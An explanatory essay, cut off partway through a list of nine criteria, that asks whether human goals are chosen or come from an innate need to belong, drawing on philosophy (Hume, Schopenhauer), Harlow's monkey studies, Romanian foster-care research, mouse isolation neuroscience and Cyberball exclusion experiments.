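# Are human desires innate, and do people choose their goals? The need to belong as a test

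## The argument and the terms it needs

On one view, human goals come from innate drives, which are motivating mechanisms, such as hunger, that develop without being learned. The psychologists Roy Baumeister and Mark Leary proposed that one such drive is the need to belong, which is a need to form and keep at least a few lasting, caring relationships. If goals come from drives that people don't choose, it can seem to follow that people don't really choose their goals either.

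Take a young woman who wants to become a surgeon. She has wanted it since school, she is studying for the entrance examination, and if a friend asked, she would say that she had chosen it. The argument that she did not choose it, at least not at bottom, has five steps:

1. Some human drives are innate.
2. The need to belong is one of them.
3. People's ambitions are expressions of innate drives, above all of the need to belong.
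4. Nobody chooses his innate drives.
5. So nobody, at bottom, chooses his goals.

A looser version of the argument circulates outside philosophy. In the blog post *Which of Your Goals Don't Come from Evolution?*, Miessler (2015) lists the wishes to be attractive, successful and respected and to raise a healthy family, and concludes that most of them, perhaps all, are "not our own, but evolution's". He compares people who think otherwise to puppets who have not looked up at their strings.

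Experiments can test premises 1 and 2, and premise 4 is hard to dispute. Most of the difficulty is in premise 3, the projection claim, and in the step from there to the conclusion. A hungry person didn't choose to be hungry but can still choose between soup and an omelette. Similarly, an ambition that expresses an unchosen drive could still be chosen. A defender also has to argue that ambitions are so closely tied to the drives they express that if the drive is unchosen, the ambition is too. Whether that is true depends on what "expression" means.

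### Three readings of one sentence

"Her ambition comes from the need to belong" can mean at least three things. A desire here is a state that disposes a person to bring something about, and usually to be pleased when it happens.

On the origin reading, the need to belong is part of the history of her ambition. Suppose she was a lonely child, and the first adult to take much notice of her was her aunt, a surgeon. She read her aunt's anatomy books so they would have something to talk about. Without the need to belong, she would not have read the books and might not have developed the ambition.

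On the means reading, she currently wants acceptance and pursues surgery to get it. Acceptance is then her final goal, something she wants for its own sake, and surgery is an instrumental goal, something she wants because it leads to something else.

The nothing-but reading is the stronger claim that she has no separate desire about surgery, not even as a means, and that when she says "I want to be a surgeon," she is only expressing her wish for acceptance.

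David Hume described a way to tell a means from a final goal in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). If someone wills an action only because he expects it to produce some good, he becomes indifferent to the action as soon as he learns that it will not. Suppose that by twenty-four the aunt is dead, the family would much rather the young woman took over their pharmacy, and her friends have stopped inviting her out because she always has to study. She knows all this. Taking over the pharmacy would bring her a warm welcome and a full table every Sunday. If surgery were only her means to acceptance, she should lose interest in it. But she turns the pharmacy down and goes back to practising surgical knots.

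The means reading is then false of her. The nothing-but reading is also false, because even if she had all the acceptance she could ask for, she would still want to do something more. The origin reading is still true, because the aunt and the anatomy books are part of how her desire began.

A defender of the projection claim can reply that she is seeking the approval of her dead aunt, or of some imagined audience. That may well be true of some people, and many ambitions surely mix love of the work with love of applause. But the defender must then explain what she would have to do to show that she was not seeking anyone's approval. If nothing she did could show this, premise 3 is no longer a claim about her.

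The origin reading has a precedent in William James, who listed roughly forty human instincts in 1890. According to Paul Griffiths and Stefan Linquist's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009), James thought that most instincts exist to give rise to habits and fade once they have done so. A life's ambition is much more than a habit, but it too can start with a drive and later continue without it.

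The nothing-but reading risks repeating a mistake that the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained about in 1919. He said his colleagues were sorting behaviour into "instincts" by what it achieved, which he thought harmless as a classification, and then treating those categories as forces in the mind. One writer had posited a pugnacious instinct and inferred that there would always be wars. "Belonging" can be misused in the same way. Surgeons, poets and football captains all tend to win some acceptance through what they do, so an observer can classify what they all do as seeking belonging without having found a common mechanism behind it.

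### What "innate" can mean

Premises 1 and 2 depend on the word "innate", which has many meanings. Griffiths and Linquist cite the biologist Patrick Bateson, who counted at least six, and a later survey by Bateson and the philosopher Matteo Mameli, who collected twenty-six candidate definitions. Four meanings matter most for the need to belong: present at birth, universal in the species, unlearned, and reliably developing. It is easier than one would expect for a trait to have some of these properties and lack others.

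A need that appeared only in toddlers could still be innate, since most people would call the changes of puberty innate even though they arrive a dozen years after birth. Universality is weak evidence that a trait is innate. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out that everybody believes water quenches thirst, and everybody learned it. The philosopher André Ariew added gut bacteria, which every human being reliably acquires from outside the body. A trait can also be acquired without being learned, as when the railway worker Phineas Gage reportedly developed new personality traits after an iron rod went through his brain.

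Bateson complained that researchers show a trait to be innate in one of these senses and then assume it is innate in another. For example, they find it at birth and infer that upbringing cannot alter it. The habit seems hard to break. Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels gave people descriptions of birdsong that varied in how fixed, typical and useful the song was. Scientists were as ready as laypeople to call the song innate based on just one of those features, though the sample of scientists was fairly small.

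In the argument about goals, "innate" means "unlearned", and it describes the drive rather than everything the drive leads to. William McDougall already thought of instincts this way in his *Introduction to Social Psychology* (1908). He saw an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice certain things, feel a particular excitement about them and have an impulse to act, and he held that experience changes both what triggers it and what it makes people do. A drive can be wholly unlearned even if the ambition that grows from it, such as wanting to perform surgery, is learned in every detail.

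Even "unlearned" is hard to establish. The classic method is to raise an animal without some experience and see whether the behaviour appears anyway. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen came to accept that such an experiment can show only that the missing experience was not needed, not what else was. Because of difficulties like this, Griffiths and others have proposed that scientists drop the word "innate". Northcott and Piccinini, in *Conceived This Way*, defend the word but treat innateness as a matter of degree. On their account, a trait is innate to the extent that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it, and acquired to the extent that outside factors do. Premise 1 does not depend on the word, because it requires only that some motivating mechanisms develop without learning, which hunger is enough to show.

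Heritability is different from innateness, though newspapers often confuse the two. It measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in a trait within a population is associated with genetic differences. A heritability of 0.49 for schizophrenia does not mean that the illness is 49 per cent innate, though a reader is likely to think so. In the earlier version of the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Griffiths gives two cases that show why. In a population of clones, the heritability of every trait is zero because there are no genetic differences, but nobody's traits would change from innate to acquired if he moved to a town of his own clones. Giving all children equal schooling raises the heritability of IQ by removing differences in environment, but it does not make intelligence more innate.

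The later version of the entry adds the example of the human head. Everyone has one, so there is no variation to attribute to genes or environment, yet few things seem more innate. The same is true of a need to belong, if everyone has it. Researchers might find that some people crave company more than others, and that the difference is partly genetic, but still not know whether the need itself is learned.

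Miessler's version of the argument has a further problem, because explaining how a desire evolved does not establish what the desire is for. Hume counted kindness to children among the "instincts originally implanted in our natures". A Darwinian can explain this instinct by saying that parents who had it raised more children who survived. But a father who gets up at three in the morning for a feverish daughter wants her fever to come down. He does not want to spread his genes, and he may never have heard of them. An adoptive father gets up too. Natural selection has no goals, so neither man can be carrying them out. Likewise, people may need company now because their ancestors needed groups to survive. It does not follow that the surgeon wants to survive on the savannah, and finding out whether she wants acceptance requires evidence about her rather than her ancestors.

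### Choosing a goal

The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "chooses" can mean three things. A person may choose a goal by deliberating, as when she weighs surgery against engineering and settles on surgery. She may choose it by endorsing it, which means that she stands behind the desire as her own rather than merely having it. Someone brought up to a family trade may endorse it wholeheartedly without ever having deliberated about it. Or she may choose a goal by being its ultimate source, so that nothing outside her accounts for the goal or for the temperament she brought to the decision. It is hard to see how anyone could do that, since to choose her own character she would already need a character to choose with.

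Premise 4 supports the conclusion only if choosing a goal means being its ultimate source. But on that meaning, the need to belong adds nothing to the argument, because any unchosen starting point would work as well. If choosing means deliberating or endorsing, she could still have chosen even if the premises are true. The argument establishes that people are not the ultimate source of their goals, but much of its shock comes from wording that suggests they have never decided anything.

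The idea that deliberation starts from an existing desire comes from Hume. In his example, a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market, and the arithmetic alone would never move him to act. We use reason to work out what causes what, but the impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain. Hume therefore concluded that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He also noticed that some desires are so calm that people mistake them for verdicts of reason, so a surgeon who is sure she decided coolly may be mistaken. But Hume does not support premise 3, because his list of original passions includes benevolence, resentment and the love of life, and he does not try to reduce them to one.

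In *Prize Essay on the Freedom of the Will* (1839), Arthur Schopenhauer granted that people are free to act as they will but denied that they are free in what they will. Later writers have summarized this as "a man can do what he wills but cannot will what he wills." The essay answered a question from the Royal Norwegian Society of Sciences, which had asked whether self-consciousness can prove the freedom of the human will. As Christopher Janaway explains in *Necessity, Responsibility and Character*, Schopenhauer's answer was no, if freedom means that some acts of will do not happen of necessity.

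In a passage reproduced on the book-summary website Sloww, he argues that people infer too much from introspection. A man looks inward and finds that he can do what he wills. He can also imagine willing the opposite, and he sees that he could then do the opposite. He concludes that he could will the opposite here and now, but he hasn't learned this by looking inward. Similarly, the surgeon could run the pharmacy if she willed it, but this doesn't show that she could have willed it as she was on the morning she refused.

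Schopenhauer thought that a person's inborn individual character determines what they will. His evidence was that two children with exactly the same upbringing and surroundings turn out fundamentally different. That is evidence about differences between people, the kind of thing heritability measures. It fits poorly with the projection claim, because a need that both children share cannot by itself explain why they want different things. His view also doesn't support the comparison of people to puppets. Logon's *Can I do what I Want?* quotes his remark that a man's will is "his actual self", so asking whether he could have willed otherwise is asking whether he could have been someone else. On that view, the surgeon is not her character's puppet, because she is not separate from her character.

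### Two lessons for machines

People have drawn opposite conclusions about machines from this kind of thinking. One is that desires rest on innate drives, which machines lack, so they cannot have desires of their own. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *Robot says*, an essay for the magazine *Aeon*, held that computers cannot have needs, cravings or desires. Her New York Times obituary, *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025), dates the essay to 2018 and quotes her view that a computer's "goals" are "empty of feeling". According to the summary in the Dukakis Institute's *Robots won’t take over the world because of their lack of emotions*, she contrasted computers with living creatures, which seek out what keeps them alive and have mechanisms for doing so, including particular hormones and neurotransmitters.

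The argument for the opposite conclusion starts from premise 4. Humans did not choose their drives either, yet their desires still count as their own. So the fact that engineers gave a machine its goals does not by itself show that the goals are not the machine's own. Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), a blog reply to Boden, partly supports this conclusion. The post agrees that no computer of the time had anything really like human motivation, but finds in Boden no convincing account of why human motives are special or why computers could not have them.

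These two lessons conflict less than they seem to. Boden objects that a machine needs nothing and feels nothing, and pointing out that humans did not choose their goals does not answer her. But her position requires every desire to have a bodily need somewhere behind it. The surgeon's case is a problem for the strongest version of that claim if her ambition has outlasted the loneliness that started it. Boden could reply that the ambition still began with loneliness, which no computer has ever felt.

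## Infant monkeys, institution-raised children and isolated mice: is the need for company innate?

For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists would have rejected premise 2. They thought that infants start out with a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and learn to want everything else. On this view, a baby comes to love its mother because she feeds it. After a few hundred meals, the baby connects her face and body with relief from hunger, and it wants her nearby even when it has just eaten.

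In *The Nature of Love*, Harlow (1958) objected that wants learned in this way fade quickly. An animal that likes a buzzer because it signals food soon loses interest when the food stops coming, but people go on loving their mothers for decades after learning to feed themselves.

### Cloth and wire

Harlow, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin, noticed that the infant rhesus monkeys he was raising on bottles became attached to the gauze nappies on their cage floors and threw tantrums when someone took the nappies away to clean them. But infant monkeys like to hold on to something soft while they drink, so softness and milk usually came together. To separate softness from milk, he built two artificial mothers. One was a block of wood padded with sponge rubber and covered in terry cloth, and the other was a frame of bare wire mesh.

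Eight newborn monkeys lived in individual cages, each with access to a cloth mother and a wire mother. Four got their milk from the cloth mother and four from the wire one, and a device recorded the time each infant spent on each mother for 165 days. All eight preferred the cloth mother. The infants fed by the wire mother stayed on her only as long as feeding required. As they got older and had more chances to learn where milk came from, they became less interested in her and more interested in the cloth mother. If love came from feeding, they should have become more attached to the wire mother instead.

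A separate group, which first met the two mothers at about eight months old, spent eight to ten hours a day on the cloth mother and less than an hour on the wire one. Harlow reported in *Love in Infant Monkeys* that this was little more than half the time that infants spent on the cloth mother if they had had her from birth, which suggests that those infants clung to her for about sixteen hours a day.

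Infant monkeys that had only a wire mother drank as much and gained as much weight as those that had only a cloth one. Harlow called the wire mother "biologically adequate but psychologically inept". When a mechanical teddy bear marched towards them beating a drum, infants ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them, and after rubbing against it they would turn to look at the bear. Infants that had known only the wire mother got no such comfort from it. In a strange room they ran to a wall, clasped their heads and rocked, whether or not it was there. Infants separated from the cloth mother at five and a half months still responded to it almost as strongly a year and a half later.

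This is strong evidence against the learned-from-feeding theory, even with only eight animals. It is weaker evidence for an innate need for company, because the infants were clinging to a padded block of wood and may only have wanted something soft to hold. In the wild, that desire would be enough to keep infants with their mothers, since a mother is usually the only soft thing available.

The four monkeys that met the mothers late are better evidence about innateness. They had spent eight months without touching another monkey or an artificial mother. When the two mothers appeared, the infants screamed and kept as far away as they could for 12 to 48 hours. Within ten days they were spending about nine hours a day on the cloth mother. They were eating solid food by then and neither mother gave milk, so feeding could not have taught them to like her. Tinbergen's caution about deprivation experiments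 applies here, since the infants could see and hear monkeys in neighbouring cages and may have learned something from them. They also lost interest in the cloth mother soon after a separation, unlike the monkeys that had had her from birth. The infants seem to have needed practice to form a lasting attachment, but not to want to cling.

One experiment hints at an interest in company as such. Harlow put infant monkeys in a dim box with a window they could open to look at something outside. Those raised without any mother showed more interest in another monkey than in either artificial mother.

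One infant also showed how much of an attachment can be learned. It was born a month early, before the laboratory had made a face for its cloth mother, so it spent 180 days with a mother whose head was a plain wooden ball. It was then given two cloth mothers with painted faces. The infant turned both heads round so that it saw only the smooth backs, and did so again each time the experimenter turned them back, until the experimenter gave up. Later it took the heads off and rolled them into its cage. Even if the infant's wish to cling was wholly innate, it had clearly learned what a mother should look like.

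### Children in Bucharest

In 2001, researchers in Romania were able to run something like the reverse of Harlow's experiment, which no one could run on children. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project recruited 136 children under 31 months old from the city's institutions, excluding those who had serious medical conditions or were about to be adopted. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* describes how the researchers randomly assigned 68 of them to foster care, which was scarcely available in Bucharest at the time, and 68 to care as usual, which at first meant staying in an institution. At the start, the two groups did not differ significantly in age, height, weight, head circumference or development. The project also followed 72 children of similar age and sex who had never lived in an institution, according to *Caregiving Quality Across Development and Secure Base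 Knowledge among Adolescents*.

Random assignment matters because families usually choose which children they take. If they choose the healthier or more sociable ones, those children will do better later even if family life does nothing for them. But children in both groups later changed homes, and the researchers did not stop those in the second group from being adopted or returning to their parents. This probably made the groups more alike, so the remaining differences may understate the effect of family life.

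Children assigned to foster care were less irritable as adolescents. *Attachment Styles in Children Living in Alternative Care*, a review of the research, reports that secure attachments were more common among children who entered foster care before 24 months than among those who entered later. Age at entry was not randomly assigned, so the children who moved later may have differed in ways other than having spent longer in institutions. *Attachment disorder symptoms in foster children* reports that inhibited symptoms, such as not turning to a carer for comfort, decreased once the children's care improved. Disinhibited symptoms, such as walking off with a stranger, decreased more slowly.

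In the latest follow-up, *Long-term cardiometabolic effects of early institutionalization and foster care*, the participants were on average 22.6 years old. Those who had lived in institutions as infants had poorer lipid metabolism than those who had not. But the foster-care group had larger waists and a higher body mass index than the group assigned to stay in institutions. Rapid catch-up growth after a child's care improves may partly explain this.

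The project shows that young children need something that a family provides and an institution doesn't. It is harder to say what that is, because moving children to foster families changed the affection, conversation, toys and food they received and gave them a consistent caregiver, all at once.

This evidence also concerns need rather than desire. Children need vitamin D and develop rickets if they get too little, but they don't desire vitamin D. In the same way, an infant could be harmed by the lack of a steady carer without wanting one. The projection claim requires a drive that moves people to act, so it needs evidence that creatures deprived of company seek it out.

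### What isolation does to a mouse

If company works like food, an animal that has gone without it should seek more and stop when it has had enough. Researchers call this social homeostasis, the regulation of social contact around a preferred level. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) looked for it in adult female mice. They separated sisters that had lived together, kept each one alone for up to five days, and then observed them during a ten-minute reunion.

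The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it then spent in contact with another mouse. This rebound levelled off after five days alone, and an hour of company satisfied a mouse that had been isolated for that long. Isolated mice were no more anxious than other mice and no more interested in objects, so they were not just restless. All six strains showed a rebound, which was weak in BALB/c and DBA, moderate in C57BL/6J, C3H/HeJ and SWR/J, and strong in FVB/NJ.

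The team then recorded neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, a small part of the hypothalamus, which also contains neurons that control hunger, thirst and sleep. One group of neurons was active while a mouse was alone and stopped firing as soon as another mouse arrived. A different group was inactive during isolation and became active on reunion. The more strongly the isolation neurons had fired, the larger the rebound tended to be.

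This correlation does not show that the neurons cause anything, so Liu and colleagues made them sensitive to light and switched them on and off. When they switched on the isolation neurons, mice that already had plenty of company looked for more. When they did this before a meeting, the size of the rebound depended on how long the light had been on. Mice also avoided the part of a chamber where the light switched these neurons on, which suggests that the activation felt bad. Switching the same neurons off made isolated mice less keen on company.

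Switching on the reunion neurons also made isolated mice less keen on company, as if they had already had some, and mice liked being where this happened. These neurons connect directly to the isolation neurons, and most are of an inhibitory type, so they could be what turns the isolation neurons off. If so, switching off the reunion neurons during a reunion should have made the mice socialise for longer, but it didn't. The team may have missed some of the reunion neurons, or mice may have another way of sensing that they have had enough company. For now, the evidence that isolation neurons produce the need is stronger than the evidence that reunion neurons end it.

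The isolation neurons send signals to several parts of the brain, and the team used light to stimulate some of these routes separately. Stimulating the route to the habenula, a region involved in unpleasant emotions, made mice avoid the place where they received the stimulation but did not make them more sociable. Stimulating a route to another part of the hypothalamus made them eat less without seeming to upset them. So the misery of being alone can be separated from the search for company, at least under artificial stimulation.

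Mice seem to rely partly on touch to tell whether they are alone. Blind mice had the same rebound as sighted mice of the same strain. When a perforated divider let mice hear and smell their sisters for three days but not touch them, the rebound was about as large as after complete isolation. A drug that dulls touch made mice take longer to be satisfied during a reunion. Borrowing from Harlow, the team then gave mice a choice between a bare tunnel and one lined with soft cloth. Isolated FVB mice preferred the cloth tunnel, but mice living in groups did not. After thirty trips through the cloth tunnel, isolated mice also had a smaller rebound when they met another mouse, while the same number of trips through a bare tunnel had no such effect. Soft cloth quietened more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons and excited about 35 per cent of the reunion neurons.

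Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016), in *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, had already found neurons with a similar role elsewhere in the brain. Dopamine is often associated with reward, and animals will work to stimulate the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain. The team studied a less familiar group of dopamine neurons, in the dorsal raphe nucleus. After mice had spent 24 hours alone, the connections that excite these neurons were stronger, while those in the ventral tegmental area showed no detectable change. Moving a whole group of mice to a new cage had no such effect, so novelty was not the cause.

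Switching these neurons on made mice spend more time near another mouse. But the mice would not work for the stimulation, and they avoided places where they had received it. Switching the neurons off prevented the usual rise in sociability after isolation and had no effect on mice that had not been isolated. Matthews and colleagues concluded that the neurons drive mice to seek company by making its absence unpleasant. Like the isolation neurons, they resemble hunger more than a desire for tasty food.

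These experiments show that the need for company rises and falls, and they identify part of the mechanism behind it. They are weaker evidence on whether mice have to learn this need, because all the mice had lived with others before being isolated. Liu and colleagues bred mice that lacked certain touch neurons, and these mice had a smaller rebound. That could be because they couldn't feel the company they were losing, or because mice have to feel others while growing up to learn to want them. The same arrangement of neurons in different strains makes an unlearned mechanism likely, but Harlow's late group is the more direct test.

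### Company and the set point

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a mathematical model of how drives like hunger produce reward. The body has a preferred level of something, called the set point. The drive depends on how far the current level is from the set point, and the reward from an event is the amount by which it reduces the drive. The model was meant for bodily needs such as food and water, but it is easy to apply to company. In a simple version,

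drive = (set point − current level)²

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose someone's set point for company is 10, her level is 4, and a visit from a friend raises it by 3. She starts 6 short, so the drive is 6², or 36. The visit brings her to 7, where the drive is 9, so the reward is 27. If the friend comes again the same day, her level rises to 10 and the drive falls to 0, so the reward is 9, a third of the first visit's. A third visit would take her past her set point to 13 and give a reward of −9.

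Squaring the distance makes the first visit worth more than the second. Without squaring, the drive would fall from 6 to 3 and then to 0, so each visit would be worth 3. The squared version fits the mouse results better, because mice that had been alone longer put more effort into reuniting.

The model also shows how an innate drive could lead to learned wants, because animals tend to repeat behavior that is rewarded. A mouse isn't born wanting to run through a cloth tunnel, but it could learn to want to if doing so were rewarded. The formula doesn't explain what counts as company or where the set point comes from. Experience may affect how strongly a mouse responds to isolation. Matthews and colleagues found that isolation changed the dorsal raphe more in mice that had previously had more cagemates.

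### A day alone

Tomova and her colleagues (2020) compared isolation with hunger in 40 healthy adults who all had regular company. Each participant spent ten hours alone, without social media, email or fiction, and on another day went ten hours without food. At the end of both days, the team scanned the participants' brains while they looked at pictures of their favourite foods, their favourite social activities and, for comparison, flowers. The team also scanned them after an ordinary day.

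After the day alone, 36 of the 40 participants felt lonelier than before. Their craving for company averaged 66 on a 100-point scale, compared with 80 for food after the fast. The craving for company also varied more from person to person.

The scan results were less clear. The team studied a part of the midbrain that is rich in dopamine neurons and responds when people crave food or drugs. When they defined this region by its anatomy, its response to pictures of food was stronger after fasting than after isolation, as expected, but its response to pictures of company was not significantly stronger after isolation than after fasting. The team then looked at the parts of each person's midbrain that responded most to novelty and the chance to win money. These parts responded more to pictures of food after fasting and more to pictures of company after isolation.

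Even in those parts, neither deprivation significantly increased the response to the missing thing compared with an ordinary day. After a day alone, however, the response to food was lower than usual. Tomova and her colleagues took this to mean that deprivation narrows motivation to whatever a person lacks. That is a sensible reading, and hungry people do lose interest in other things. But it doesn't show that the brain responds more strongly to the sight of friends after a day without them.

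The team also trained a computer program to tell pictures of food from pictures of flowers using the brain activity of hungry participants, then tested whether it could tell social pictures from flowers after isolation. It was right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, but it did about as well after an ordinary day. Participants who reported more craving for company on a questionnaire had a stronger brain response to the social pictures. This was the best link between the scans and what people felt, but it did not hold for the ratings they gave inside the scanner.

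Stijovic, Forbes and colleagues (2023), in *Homeostatic Regulation of Energetic Arousal During Acute Social Isolation*, ran a similar comparison without the scanner. Thirty women each spent three eight-hour days in a comfortable laboratory room. One day included meals and four half-hour calls with friends and family, one had meals but no calls, and one had calls but no meals. Without calls, the women's desire for company was about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale than on the day with both. Without meals, their desire for food was about 35 points higher. Both kinds of deprivation left them similarly tired and low on energy. Neither raised their reported stress or their levels of the stress hormone cortisol.

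On the ordinary day, loneliness and the desire for company increased despite the calls, but hunger did not. Perhaps calls satisfy the need for company less well than meals satisfy hunger. If touch matters to people as it does to mice, video calls would lack something important, though the experiment did not test this.

The same team also used data from 87 adults in Austria, Italy and Germany who answered questions on their phones several times a day during the first Covid lockdown. The researchers compared days when participants had seen or spoken to nobody with days when they had some contact. People were slightly lonelier on the isolated days but, contrary to the team's prediction, wanted company less. This drop was largest in the most sociable people. Energy was lower on isolated days only among people who lived alone or were especially sociable.

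An ordinary explanation for the drop is that people in the field partly decided for themselves when to be alone, whereas in the laboratory the researchers decided who would be alone and when. Someone who doesn't feel like talking is less likely to ring a friend. Stijovic and colleagues suggest another possibility, that lonely people come to see others as more threatening and so approach them less.

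Either way, the simple set-point model has difficulty explaining the result. Loneliness went up while the desire for company went down, but the model represents both with one number, the distance from the set point. A defender could say that the set point moved. If a person's level of company falls from 7 to 4 during a lockdown while her set point falls from 10 to 6, the distance shrinks from 3 to 2 and the drive, which is its square, falls from 9 to 4. She then wants less company even though she has less. Stijovic and colleagues do describe social set points as flexible. But unless someone first measures the set point independently, a defender can move it to fit any result, and no result could count against the model.

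### How far the evidence reaches

Similar brain responses do not prove that two needs are of the same kind. Tomova and her colleagues got their clearest result in parts of the midbrain chosen because they respond to winning money, which is not a basic need like food. Activity there is a sign that a person wants something, whether or not the want is innate. Activity in some regions of the striatum and cortex differed between craving food and craving company. There is also little sign that the two cravings share a hormone. *Hungry for compliments?* found no association between levels of the hunger hormone ghrelin and the brain's response to social rewards. The behaviour of the mice is a better reason to compare company to food, because they looked for more company after going without it and stopped when they had had enough.

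Isolation might also just make animals and people want stimulation of any kind. Chang, Cheng and colleagues found that male mice isolated for a week in adolescence explored both objects and other mice more (*Oxytocin signaling in the ventral tegmental area mediates social isolation-induced craving*, 2025). Tomova, Towner and colleagues linked isolation in human adolescents to more reward seeking (*Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning*, 2025). Boredom also explained some, but not all, of the tiredness in the Vienna laboratory. But general restlessness cannot explain why Liu's mice showed no extra interest in objects, or why Tomova's adults responded less to pictures of food. There seems to be a specific desire for company, which may come with a more general desire for stimulation, at least in the young.

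The variation between animals and between people is a more serious problem for the projection claim than for premise 2. A drive can be innate and still be stronger in some individuals than in others, as hunger is. But the projection claim ranks the need to belong above all other drives as the source of people's ambitions, so that need must be strong in nearly everyone. Some mouse strains showed almost no rebound. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, a week alone increased the craving for company in adolescent males but not in adults of the same strain. Among Tomova's participants, those who were already lonelier craved company less after a day alone. If an ambitious person cares little for company, his ambition presumably comes from somewhere else.

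The largest gap is between contact and belonging. Running through a cloth tunnel makes a mouse want less company, but it doesn't give the mouse the kind of lasting relationship that Baumeister and Leary described. Liu and colleagues did have some evidence of a preference for the familiar, since isolation made mice less inclined to favour newcomers. Better evidence comes from animals that form pairs. In their review, *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, Vitale and Smith (2022) report that separation from a mate makes prairie voles, which are monogamous, more anxious only if the pair had a strong bond, so the vole misses that particular mate rather than company in general. They also report that isolated male marmosets had a smaller rise in the stress hormone cortisol if they could hear their mate's calls, even without touch.

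Loneliness in people depends on more than contact too, since a person can be lonely in a crowd or content alone. According to NCCIH's *New Study Shows Similarities in Brain’s Craving Responses* (2020), a summary from a US government health institute, Tomova and her colleagues saw the next question as how much contact, and what kind, would satisfy the craving. A massage should help if people need touch, and a busy café might help if they need company, but if they need to belong, they could have both every day and still be lonely.

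## People excluded from a ball game: testing the need to belong

One afternoon in the mid-1980s, a Frisbee hit the psychologist Kipling Williams in the back as he sat in a park with his dog. He threw it back to the two strangers who owned it, they returned it, and the three of them played catch for a few minutes until the strangers stopped throwing it to him. He recalls in Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion* that this was funny at first but soon made him feel foolish and hurt. He had long wanted to study ostracism (ignoring and excluding someone), and he realised he could recreate this game in a laboratory.

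The result was a computer game called Cyberball. The participant sees two cartoon players on a screen and believes that other people control them, but a program does. When she gets the ball, she clicks on the player she wants to throw it to. Included participants receive about a third of the throws, while excluded participants get the ball once or twice at the start and never again. A typical game has 30 throws and lasts less than five minutes. Afterwards the participant usually answers questions about four things that Williams thinks people need: belonging, self-esteem, control and a sense that their existence is meaningful.

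*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 Cyberball experiments with 11,869 participants. On the first measure after the game, excluded participants scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded participant did worse than about 91 per cent of included participants. In 19 experiments that used the standard game and asked about needs immediately, the difference was 2.05 standard deviations. On the last measure, taken about five minutes after the game on average, the difference was roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation. But in *When a Negative Experience Sticks With You*, excluded participants still reported a more negative impact several hours after leaving the laboratory, although the researchers had already debriefed them.

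These are very large effects for a dull game with strangers. But a participant who never gets the ball has little control over the game, so some of her answers may just be accurate descriptions of it. Effects on how people treated others, such as how much they gave to charity, were smaller. The results varied widely, even among the 19 similar experiments. About 97 per cent of the studies with a recorded country came from the United States or other Western countries, and the average participant was about 20, so Cyberball studies provide little evidence about whether the reaction is universal.

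### Excluded by a computer

Williams and his colleagues tried to find a version of the game that wouldn't hurt. In *How low can you go?*, they convinced participants that they were playing against a computer, and exclusion still hurt to a comparable degree. Karen Gonsalkorale and Williams told participants that the other players belonged to the Ku Klux Klan, and exclusion hurt as much as when the players were people like themselves. *Is Ostracism by a Despised Outgroup Really Hurtful?* describes a direct replication and a small meta-analysis, in which exclusion by a despised group did not hurt significantly less. People even felt bad about not getting the ball when each catch would have cost them money, or when the ball was a bomb that could "kill" the players.

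Williams concluded that people first respond to exclusion by reflex, and only afterwards consider who is excluding them and why. Such a reflex could have evolved because failing to notice a real exclusion could once have been fatal, while a false alarm did little harm.

If the first response is a reflex, circumstances should change it less than they change later responses. Hartgerink and colleagues tested this using 52 experiments that varied something besides exclusion, such as who the other players were. These factors affected the first measures at least as much as the last ones. The pattern Williams predicted did appear when they looked only at his standard needs questionnaires, but they had just three experiments with delayed answers. The response is fast and hard to reason away, but it probably isn't as automatic as a reflex.

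The computer result also makes it less clear what Cyberball measures, since nobody expects a lasting friendship with a ball-throwing program. A defender of the need to belong can say that the alarm responds to superficial signs of exclusion, much as a soft cloth tunnel partly satisfied isolated mice. That is plausible, but then the experiment tests the alarm and not whether it serves a need for relationships.

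### Two conditions and nine criteria

In *The Need to Belong*, Baumeister and Leary (1995) set two conditions for satisfying the need. A person must have frequent contact with a few others, and this contact should be at least mostly free of conflict and ideally pleasant. She must also believe that these people care about her and will continue to. Ideally the concern is mutual, but Baumeister and Leary thought that receiving it might be enough.

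Baumeister and Leary predicted that neither arguing with an enemy nor chatting with a different stranger every day would satisfy the need to belong, because people need contact that is pleasant and with someone they have a bond with. They cited evidence that lonely people spend about as much time with others as everyone else does, but less of it with friends and family. A bond without contact isn't enough either. Couples who lived apart for work valued their marriages but missed small talk, and found phone calls better for practical matters than for enjoying each other's company.

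The need to belong also differs from attachment to one person. The psychiatrist John Bowlby's early work traced adult attachments to the child's tie to its mother. Baumeister and Leary thought the need could be directed at anyone, and that a new relationship could eventually replace a lost one.

They proposed nine criteria for a fundamental motive, and reviewed a large body of research to see whether the need to belong met them:

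1. It has effects in most circumstances. In one experiment, boys who had never met quickly became loyal to groups that researchers had assigned them to at random. In others, people favoured their own group even when a lottery had decided who was in it.
2. It affects emotions. Many widows grieved severely even when their marriages had been unhappy.
3. It affects thinking. When people take turns reading words aloud, they remember their own words well but forget the ones just before and after. The same thing happens around the words their dating partners read.
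4. People suffer lasting harm if it goes unsatisfied. Married cancer patients survived longer than single ones, even after researchers allowed for smoking, treatment and the timing of the diagnosis.
5. It makes people seek what they lack, accept substitutes and stop when they have enough. Women in prison, cut off from their families, have formed pretend ones with other prisoners as parents, children and grandparents.
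6. Everyone has it. People in every society belong to small groups that meet face to face.
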